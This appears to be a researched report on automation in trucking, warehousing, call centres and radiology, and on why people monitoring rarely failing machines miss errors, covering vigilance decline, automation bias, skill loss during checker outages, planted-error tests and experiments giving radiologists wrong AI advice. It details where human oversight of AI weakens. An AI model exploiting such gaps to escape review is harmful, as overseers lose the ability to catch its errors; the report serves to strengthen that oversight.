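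Some of this other work already exists as separate jobs. In 2025 the truck transportation industry employed 900,880 heavy-truck drivers, 98,480 people who moved freight by hand and 56,870 mechanics, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. Median pay was $29.00 an hour for the drivers, $28.76 for the mechanics and $22.01 for the freight handlers. At those medians, a driver who moved into freight handling would earn about a quarter less. The two smaller occupations would have to grow several-fold to absorb the drivers.

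The industry as a whole had 1,471,300 employees in October 2026, about 5,000 more than in July. So far the freight market explains changes in employment better than automation does. In 2023 output fell by 4.4 percent and labour input by 4.1 percent, as expected when customers ship less. In 2024 output rose by 0.6 percent while labour input fell by another 3 percent, but Aurora's driverless runs began only the following year, so they do not explain that drop. Driverless fleets are still far too small to show in a count of 900,000 drivers.

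### Warehouse and call-centre jobs

US warehouse employment grew by 29 percent during the pandemic, from 1.475 million in 2020 to 1.899 million in 2022, then fell slightly to 1.882 million in 2024, according to *Full-time and part-time employees*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. A separate monthly FRED series, *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*, shows 55,000 fewer jobs in January 2026 than a year earlier. The decline has since slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,839,700 warehouse employees in August 2026 and 1,836,400 in November.

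Online shopping surged in the same years, which suggests that demand drove most of the rise. Automation might explain part of the later stall, but so might a return to ordinary growth in orders. FRED's *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing* shows that total hours in 2025 were 1.5 percent below the 2022 peak and slightly above 2024, but this does not settle the question. Isolating the effect of robots would require data on how many goods those hours moved, which neither jobs nor hours measure. Pay for this kind of work is low, with people who move freight and stock by hand earning a median of $37,680 across the whole economy in 2024, compared with $57,440 for heavy-truck drivers.

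Customer service is the only one of the four industries with a clear official forecast of decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* counts 2,666,000 jobs in 2025, with median pay of $21.53 an hour, and projects 141,800 fewer by 2035. This is the third-largest loss in the Bureau's *Occupations with the largest job declines*, after cashiers and general office clerks. The decline is gradual, though. The Bureau still expects about 289,500 openings a year as people leave, so employers could reach the lower number by not replacing roughly one leaver in twenty. The count also includes staff outside call centres, such as those who handle returns in shops.

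The Bureau attributes the decline to self-service systems that handle simple requests, and expects some companies to keep people for complex ones such as refunds or questions about insurance coverage. The projected decline does not reflect a recession, because the Bureau assumes full employment in 2035. Offshoring is harder to rule out, because moving a job abroad lowers the US count just as automating it does, and the Bureau's explanation does not mention offshoring. The Bureau's new index of exposure to AI places customer service in the highest group, but TechInformed notes that the index ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or complete and does not predict that the jobs will disappear.

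In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that employment in transportation and warehousing will grow by 3.1 percent by 2035 and that office support occupations will shrink by 4 percent. These projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, but AI may already have made that assumption false. The Bureau warns that if technology advances much faster, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results".

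| Industry | Core task | Share of time on it | Roles that remain | Direction of employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Reading scans | 36% of the day in Vancouver, 39–54% on narrower bases | Procedures, planning scans, advising doctors, signing reports | Rising |
| Trucking | Driving | At most 11 hours in a 14-hour period | Loading, securing cargo, inspection, paperwork | Nearly flat in late 2026; heavy-truck drivers projected to rise 4% from 2024 to 2034 |
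| Warehousing | Moving and picking goods | Not recorded in the job counts | Packing awkward items, freeing jammed robots | Sharp rise to 2022, slightly down since |
| Call centres | Answering routine requests | Not recorded in the job counts | Complaints, refunds, complex questions | Customer service jobs projected to fall 5% from 2025 to 2035 |

### Changed work under the same job title

Employment trends are weaker evidence about residual roles than they seem, because people in most of these jobs still do the core task. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all. About 60 percent of the available models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which make up a minority of US scans. Nearly all truck drivers still drive. The growth in radiology shows that a job can thrive while machines take over small parts of its core task, but not whether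 it would thrive after they took over the rest.

Occupation codes also hide changes in what people do. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that technology can change an occupation's mix of tasks without changing overall demand for the occupation. Someone who sits behind the wheel of a self-driving truck may still appear in the statistics as a truck driver, and a call-centre worker who now approves refunds drafted by software is still a customer service representative.

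Changes that employment counts miss can matter more for oversight than the number of jobs. The largest savings in Langlotz's model come from two kinds of software. One drafts reports for a radiologist to review and sign, which saves an assumed 20 percent of interpretation time. The other clears normal scans with no human review, and the model assumes that this software handles half of all mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays. Radiologists would catch no errors on those scans. If imaging grew fast enough, the country could employ as many radiologists as before while half its mammograms received no human review. Langlotz's estimate also leaves out the time radiologists would need to monitor the software once it was in use.

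## Theory and experiments on monitoring a machine that rarely fails

A person monitoring software that drafts reports or drives trucks may wait weeks for a mistake that matters. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, first among radar operators and later in control rooms and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew on experience from industrial plants and flight decks to argue that automation can increase the problems with human operators that designers hope to remove.

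### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the plant as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot automate, an arbitrary collection of difficult tasks, often with little support for them. The operator must also watch the automatic system and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

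Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. Experienced operators can change a process setting with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas with inexperienced operators it swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced again, and can't easily tell a fault in the plant from the effect of their own clumsy correction. A takeover also tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so it needs more skill than routine manual operation.

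Operators also lose their knowledge of the process, because people remember what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, and that their successors would never have run the process by hand. A trucking company that recruits experienced drivers as observers could have the same problem a generation later.

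Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly has to take over has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge saw two obstacles to monitoring. First, people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens, so an alarm has to detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking operators to log the readings does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Second, a computer may make decisions faster than a person and use more information, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This check is weak if the company installed the computer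 because human judgement was not good enough.

The second obstacle matters less when people can recognise a failure more easily than they could avoid it. Anyone can see a truck drift out of its lane, even if they couldn't reproduce the software's calculations. The obstacle is more serious when the software has better judgement than people, for example when it finds a pattern that few of them can see.

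Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice from everyday work. A company would have to pay for that training even though its operators seem to have the least to do.

### Three ways to miss the same failure

Automation bias, vigilance decrement and loss of situation awareness can each lead a person to miss a failure, but they are separate problems. Automation bias is the tendency to give the machine too much weight. Vigilance decrement means that people detect less the longer they keep watch. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on around them, which they can lose when a machine does the work.

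Suppose a self-driving truck fails to detect a stalled car at night. An observer with automation bias trusts the display, which shows a clear lane. An observer whose vigilance has declined is facing the road but does not notice the car. An observer who has lost situation awareness sees the car but does not know whether the next lane is free. A break would help the second observer more than the first. Even a rested, sceptical and well-informed observer may have lost the skill to handle the truck.

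A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, cited in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions had not prevented it. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they form their own. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions stop paying close attention to what they approve.

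A person in a truck cab has some protection from this, because they can see the road through the windscreen without relying on the software. A remote operator usually sees only what the truck's cameras and sensors send, and the software may choose which truck to show and suggest what that truck should do. Showing the camera picture before the suggestion might help the operator form an independent view, but not if the camera has failed.

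### How attention declines on watch

British airborne radar observers in the Second World War missed more German submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to look carefully. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth began the first systematic experiments on the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. In Mackworth's clock test, participants watched for up to two hours as a pointer moved the same distance every second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants were asked to report the skips.

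Participants' accuracy in Mackworth's clock experiment fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly. Later studies found that at least half of the eventual loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, a short review of the experiment, reports that a half-hour break led to a full recovery. A telephone message encouraging participants to try harder also improved their performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Warning them in advance about a period of special danger had no effect.

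Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely events "humanly impossible", which is too strong for these results. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces performance curves from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85 percent of signals at the start and 75 percent at the end. In the other two, detection fell from roughly 70 percent to slightly above 50 percent, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other. Someone who catches half the signals is still useful, but these people missed between 15 and 33 percent even when fresh, so more frequent breaks alone would not have made them reliable.

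The curves come from laboratory tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Trucks allowed on the road would fail dangerously much less often, and people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so the results may overstate how well people would monitor a truck. But they may instead understate it, because a truck drifting across a lane is much easier to notice than a skipped clock step, which is brief and faint.

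Researchers still disagree about why detection declines. People may become worse at telling a signal from its background, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or stop attending to the display. The remedy depends on the cause. An employer could encourage overly cautious observers to report doubtful cases, but that would not help observers who have stopped paying attention.

Watching several things at once has mixed effects. In a 1963 experiment, people monitoring three displays got worse from the first signal onward. In other experiments from the 1960s, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. A remote operator with several trucks might therefore stay more alert than an observer watching one empty road but still miss more signals in total. Remote staff can also swap with a colleague every half-hour,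 which is much harder to arrange in a cab between Dallas and Houston.

### Why people miss rare targets

Mackworth's participants had only a moment to notice each signal, but people also miss rare targets when they can search for as long as they want. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 percent. The share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

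One objection is that people miss some of these targets because they answer too hastily. Fleck (2007) found that people who rarely see a target get used to answering quickly, and often realise too late that a target was there. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. Haste probably isn't the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in ordinary clinical work. If it were, a button to undo the last decision would solve much of the problem.

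Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists had agreed to take part but could not tell which cases were tests. About 1 percent of all the cases they read contained cancer. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases contained cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent missed in the clinic. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory.

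The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. Radiologists wrongly recalled 20 percent of healthy patients in the clinic, compared with 27 percent in the laboratory. This is what we would expect if rarity made them demand stronger evidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

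People can be much worse at detecting extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a game in which players looked for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found only 27 percent of items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

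Mind wandering may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 participants' searches for targets that appeared 10 percent and 50 percent of the time, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

An observer in a cab sees the software brake correctly thousands of times for each time it brakes too late, so a dangerous failure is an extremely rare target. Remote operators who advise stopped trucks on request are in a better position, because nearly every case they open contains a problem. But if they also glance at the moving trucks between calls, they are again looking for rare targets.

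### Out of the control loop

People who control a process keep track of it because each action depends on what happened before. When they only watch, they can lose track even if they are paying attention, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this by varying how much control people had over an automated aid. People who passively received its decisions understood the situation less well, and this was associated with slower decisions after the aid failed. Keeping people involved in some decisions reduced this loss of understanding, which suggests that how a company divides work between people and machines matters as well as how much it automates.

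Driving-simulator studies of takeover time usually measure how long a driver takes to respond after the automation sounds an alert. Measuring only the time until the driver touches the wheel or the brake can be misleading, because the driver may still not know what is in the next lane. A truck at 65 miles an hour travels about 29 metres a second, so it would cover 145 metres if a safety driver needed five seconds to take over, and 580 metres if the driver needed 20. Because timing starts with the alert, these studies don't cover silent failures, which the driver has to notice before starting to take over.

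Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops. If it takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. When a failure develops at a speed between these two, they may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

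This makes a strong case for a truck that can stop safely by itself. Once it has stopped, a remote operator has time to look around and advise it, even without having followed its journey. Expecting the operator to rescue a moving truck would be much less realistic, particularly just after helping another one. They would have to work out the speed, the traffic and the fault almost at once.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

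Automation erodes some skills faster than others. In a 2014 simulator study, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept most of their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but lost more of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Margondai and colleagues describe the weakened skills as situation awareness, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, and add that automation increased mind-wandering. Gan and Gan cite a broader review, which found that unused cognitive and accuracy-based skills also decline faster than physical ones.

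Hand-flying still depends on practice. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. This fits Casner's results if pilots keep most of their manual skill but vary in how polished it is. The 2016 study was observational, so pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

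If drivers resemble pilots, an observer who used to drive trucks could probably still steer and brake after a year of watching. The observer might find it harder to work out that a sensor is misreading the road, or to choose between the shoulder and the next exit. A remote operator's job is almost entirely that kind of thinking. Regular calls from stuck trucks would give the operator some practice at it, but only on the problems that the trucks report.

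### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Companies decide how much practice their staff get, and a reliable machine gives them a reason to provide less. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this decision. In their example, an organisation's staff review changes to important software with the help of an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The staff's ability to verify changes helps protect the software whether or not the checker is working, but it is much more valuable when the checker is down.

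The model combines three sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains a particular error. They are what people can see without special training, the skill that the organisation maintains, and the automated checker. Together they determine *d*′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell an error from correct work. In the illustration,

*d*′² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution.

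The reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of correct work. At that rate, the share of errors they detect is Φ(*d*′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Under the formula, human skill adds less to detection when the checker is good. With no checker, raising human skill from 0 to 1 increases detection from about 13 to 30 percent. If a checker contributes 16, the same change in skill increases detection only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. An organisation that pays for practice and training would therefore see little return while the checker works.

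Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in their checkers. All the figures below are results of the model, not measurements.

| Checker | Its contribution to *d*′² | Human skill kept | Detection while it works | At the start of an outage | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
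| Strongest | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker stops routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails after working well for a long time, the organisation's staff miss 78.5 percent of errors, not far below the 87.4 percent that people without special training would miss. The managers foresee this loss of skill and bear the full cost of every error, but still find that more practice isn't worth the expense.

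On average they are right, given the model's assumptions. Over a long history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During outages, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. This trade may be acceptable for minor software faults, but less so if a single error during an outage could kill someone. A rule that staff must always be able to detect at least half of the errors without the checker would cost the organisation with the strongest checker about 15 percent more, and would cost the other two nothing because they already meet it.

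Liability also affects the result. If the organisation with the middle checker bore only 30 percent of the harm from errors, it would keep much less skill, and detection at the start of an outage would be 23 percent instead of 50. A firm that is legally liable for a failure therefore has more reason to maintain its staff's skill than one that can leave most of the harm to others.

In the model, the organisation loses 15 percent of its skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. A working checker has a 3 percent chance of failing in the next period, and an outage has an 88 percent chance of continuing into the next. Gan and Gan chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from a real workplace. During an outage the checker contributes nothing, everyone knows that it is down, and errors are no more common than at other times. If the cause of an outage also introduced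 errors, the managers' calculation would leave too small a reserve.

The central result also requires the checker to substitute for reviewers' skill. Some tools instead help experts most, because experts can interpret the output. In the model, substitution holds at every level of evidence if reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3 percent of correct work. Under a stricter limit on false flags, it can fail when the checker is weak, but it holds again once the checker can detect at least half of the errors with little human help.

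### More false alarms and late retraining

An organisation that loses its checker can respond at once by flagging more work. If the staff with the strongest checker accept false alarms on 20 percent of correct work instead of 5 percent, their detection at the start of the outage rises from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any new skill. In a review of 10,000 changes, 10 of which contain an error, they would catch five errors instead of two, but would flag about 2,000 correct changes instead of about 500. This is worthwhile if they can hold the flagged changes until the checker returns, but much less so if each flag stops a truck on a motorway.

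Retraining is too slow to do the same job, because errors that pass before it takes effect have already been missed. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation needs a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after an outage begins. If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. To stay at 1 or above until then, it has to start with about 1.37. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to work, the organisation needs to start with *q*^−(*L*−1) times the required level.

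The organisation can keep a smaller reserve of skilled people if trainees are due to finish during the outage, or if working without the checker restores people's skill quickly. It may need no human reserve if a second checker is available or it can safely suspend the service. A hospital cannot stop reading emergency scans for a week, but a trucking company that can park its whole fleet when monitoring fails needs fewer skilled monitors than one whose trucks have to keep moving.

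An outage is still easier to handle than a silent failure, because everyone knows about it. When the checker fails silently, nobody knows to accept more false alarms or start retraining. Gan and Gan suggest regularly testing the checker on new cases with known answers, which could reveal deterioration before anyone declares an outage.

### Practice, simulators and planted errors

Automation does not have to erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But those students were still learning mathematics in class, whereas someone monitoring a machine may no longer do any of the work. After endoscopists began using AI routinely, they found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, though critics dispute whether lost skill was the cause.

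Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A trucking company could have its observers drive part of a route every week. Where this is impractical, operators can practice on simulators. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. A review cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional training for specific medical skills. Simulators are less useful for failures nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses.

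Employers can also plant errors and see whether people find them. Many countries require a version of this at airports, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners immediately afterwards that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such tests help people find real targets. The researchers had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10 percent of which contained a T. When they added 50 screens with feedback on whether there was a target, students found more of the targets on the ordinary screens, and false alarms remained rare.

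In a second experiment, participants looked for both T and O, and detection of each letter improved more when the researchers planted it more often. Planting targets seems to have worked mainly by making a target feel more common. An employer who plants only the errors it already knows about may therefore do little to improve detection of new ones. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies for human error (training, procedures and design), which can also make a problem worse.

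Other evidence on planted targets is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve detection of rare targets, and only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback worked. Unlike in Becker's experiment, these periods also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. They might still help where only one person reads each mammogram.

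Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid some of this loss of trust if people learn immediately that each one was a test. Such tests would be easier to run with remote operators than in a truck cab. Remote operators could receive a recording of a past failure among their normal calls, while a realistic test in a cab would require making a real truck drive badly.

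Testing also takes time that staff could spend on other work, and checking everything is tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Measuring skill accurately also takes many cases. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases would estimate the middle organisation's *d*′² with a standard error of about 0.8. Without practice or training, its *d*′² would fall by only 0.37 in one period, so a single test of that size could easily miss the decline in its staff's skill.

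## Experiments with radiologists given wrong AI advice

Radiologists should be better placed than most people to catch a machine's mistakes. They have the same image as the software, can read it without help, and can overrule the result before it affects the patient. Several research teams have tested how often radiologists catch such mistakes by showing them wrong AI advice.

### When the AI misses a cancer

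In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms twice while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, first worked alone. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 cases, raised a false alarm in another 14, and was right about the remaining 32.

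Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it, or about ten of the 14 cancers compared with five or six. The readers therefore had the skill to find most of these cancers, but often missed them when they could see the AI's output. A hospital would greatly overestimate how many of the AI's misses its radiologists would catch if it based the estimate on how well they read alone.

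When the AI raised false alarms on healthy cases, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of them, compared with 21 percent when working alone, although wrong marks might be expected to make readers more suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

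Alternatively, the readers may simply have recalled fewer patients in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI displayed. The eye tracking is some evidence against this. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On the false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reported that correct advice did not change how readers looked at the images. A general change between the rounds should have affected the cases with correct advice too.

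Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to readers searching less. But the number of fixations differed by less than one in a 25-second reading, which seems too small to explain why readers missed twice as many cancers. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readings took longer with four or more marks (a median of 34 seconds) than with none (25 seconds). These aims conflict for any given algorithm, since lowering its threshold finds more cancers by marking more areas.

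### How much experience helps

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Before grading each image, they saw a grade that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggested grades were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

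| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists graded cases correctly despite wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these cases wrong. The gaps probably overstate how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with reading alone, because right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column.

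Experience protected doctors better in two small studies of other scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, doctors read brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 percent with it, while very experienced readers rated 63 percent as unremarkable both times. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow*, the AI's outlines of lymphoma sometimes left out diseased areas. Trainees overlooked 3 of 15 omissions and consultants overlooked none. Active lymphoma usually looks bright on a PET scan, so an omission is probably easier to notice than a faint cancer on a mammogram.

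### Why accurate AI did not help on average

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first issued in 2023) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers used the AI's real predictions, right or wrong, and planted no errors. The AI gave a probability for each condition, and the radiologists reported their own probabilities and whether they would treat or follow up.

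The experiment had three designs. In the largest, 159 radiologists read each patient's case once, under one of the four conditions. Another 33 read each of 60 cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues could use the two smaller designs to see how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed. They judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

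The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their estimates came no closer on average to the specialists' opinion. Clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4 percent. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

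Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own, so they gave the AI's much too little weight. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray.

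In a hypothetical case, a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 percent, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely when the condition is present as when it is absent. If the AI has detected something entirely new that the radiologist had not considered, the correct estimate is 50 percent. If it has only responded to a shadow that the radiologist already took into account, the correct estimate is still 20 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say about 30 percent, which is too low in the first situation and too high in the second.

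Counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate than working without the AI, whereas underweighting alone would only waste some of the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how double counting should move a radiologist's estimate, and measured the change in average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with AI |
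|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes almost exactly cancel.

Given these mistakes, the best policy in the study usually assigned a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Even when missing a condition was treated as very harmful, the policy involved radiologists in only 51 percent of cases. They would add no detection in the other 49 percent, which the policy left to the AI because its error rate was low there. The AI was an academic model from 2019, so the division of cases might be quite different with a current system.

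### Too much trust or too little?

The experiments that found automation bias and those that found underweighting of the AI partly measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The mammogram experiments counted how often people followed wrong advice, while Agarwal and colleagues tested whether people gave the AI more or less weight than its evidence warranted. Someone who gives sensible weight to a usually accurate AI will still sometimes follow its wrong advice.

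The net effect of AI advice therefore depends heavily on case mix. Suppose an AI tool misses 10 percent of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Taib's experiment. Readers would miss 3.2 more of every 100 cancers, but a 3.6-point improvement on the cancers the AI finds would offset that loss. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* shows a similar balance in an ordinary mix of patients. AI led residents to correct wrong diagnoses in 4.1 percent of cases and to abandon right ones in 1.5 percent. A study of only the cases in which residents abandoned right diagnoses would have found automation bias, even though the tool improved diagnosis overall.

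The form of the advice probably matters too. Agarwal's radiologists received a number for each condition and had to give their own, so they had to consider every condition. When the mammography tool missed a cancer, Taib's readers saw no mark there and had no reason to look again. Taib's readers would presumably have abandoned only their most doubtful findings if they had given the AI as little weight as Agarwal's radiologists did, but they lost almost half.

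In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. The software displayed its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle at 60 percent or more. At that cut-off, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the software's output from the start, and by 11 points among those who read the X-ray first. The software's confidence barely differed on either side of the cut-off, so the triangle itself seems to have influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start.

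The choice of measure can also hide the influence of wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents with wrong estimates of cancer risk. Even when the residents graded the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4 percent of the time. The choice of measure is a weaker explanation for Agarwal's result, because the radiologists in that study also made treatment decisions and the pattern was similar. Case mix probably explains most of the apparent contradiction, and the form of the advice probably explains some of the rest. To separate these two effects, researchers would have to give the same readers the same wrong advice both as marks and as probabilities.

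### Checking a draft or another reader's marks

Radiologists increasingly edit reports drafted by software, which is closer to checking than to taking advice. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of editing in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, with one qualified radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. They had the language model GPT-4 write the drafts from existing reports and add one to three errors to half of the drafts.

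Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with assistance, or 24 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent saving that Langlotz assumed for this kind of software. There were about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 final assisted reports and 11 in the 29 ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly 15 of the assisted reports had started with planted errors, so the readers must have removed many of them, unless most were too minor to count as clinically significant. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors survived, which would have directly measured how well the readers caught them. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

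The drafting software also highlighted every abnormal finding it reported, whether or not it was real. This made invented findings easy for a reader to check, but the software could not highlight findings it had missed.

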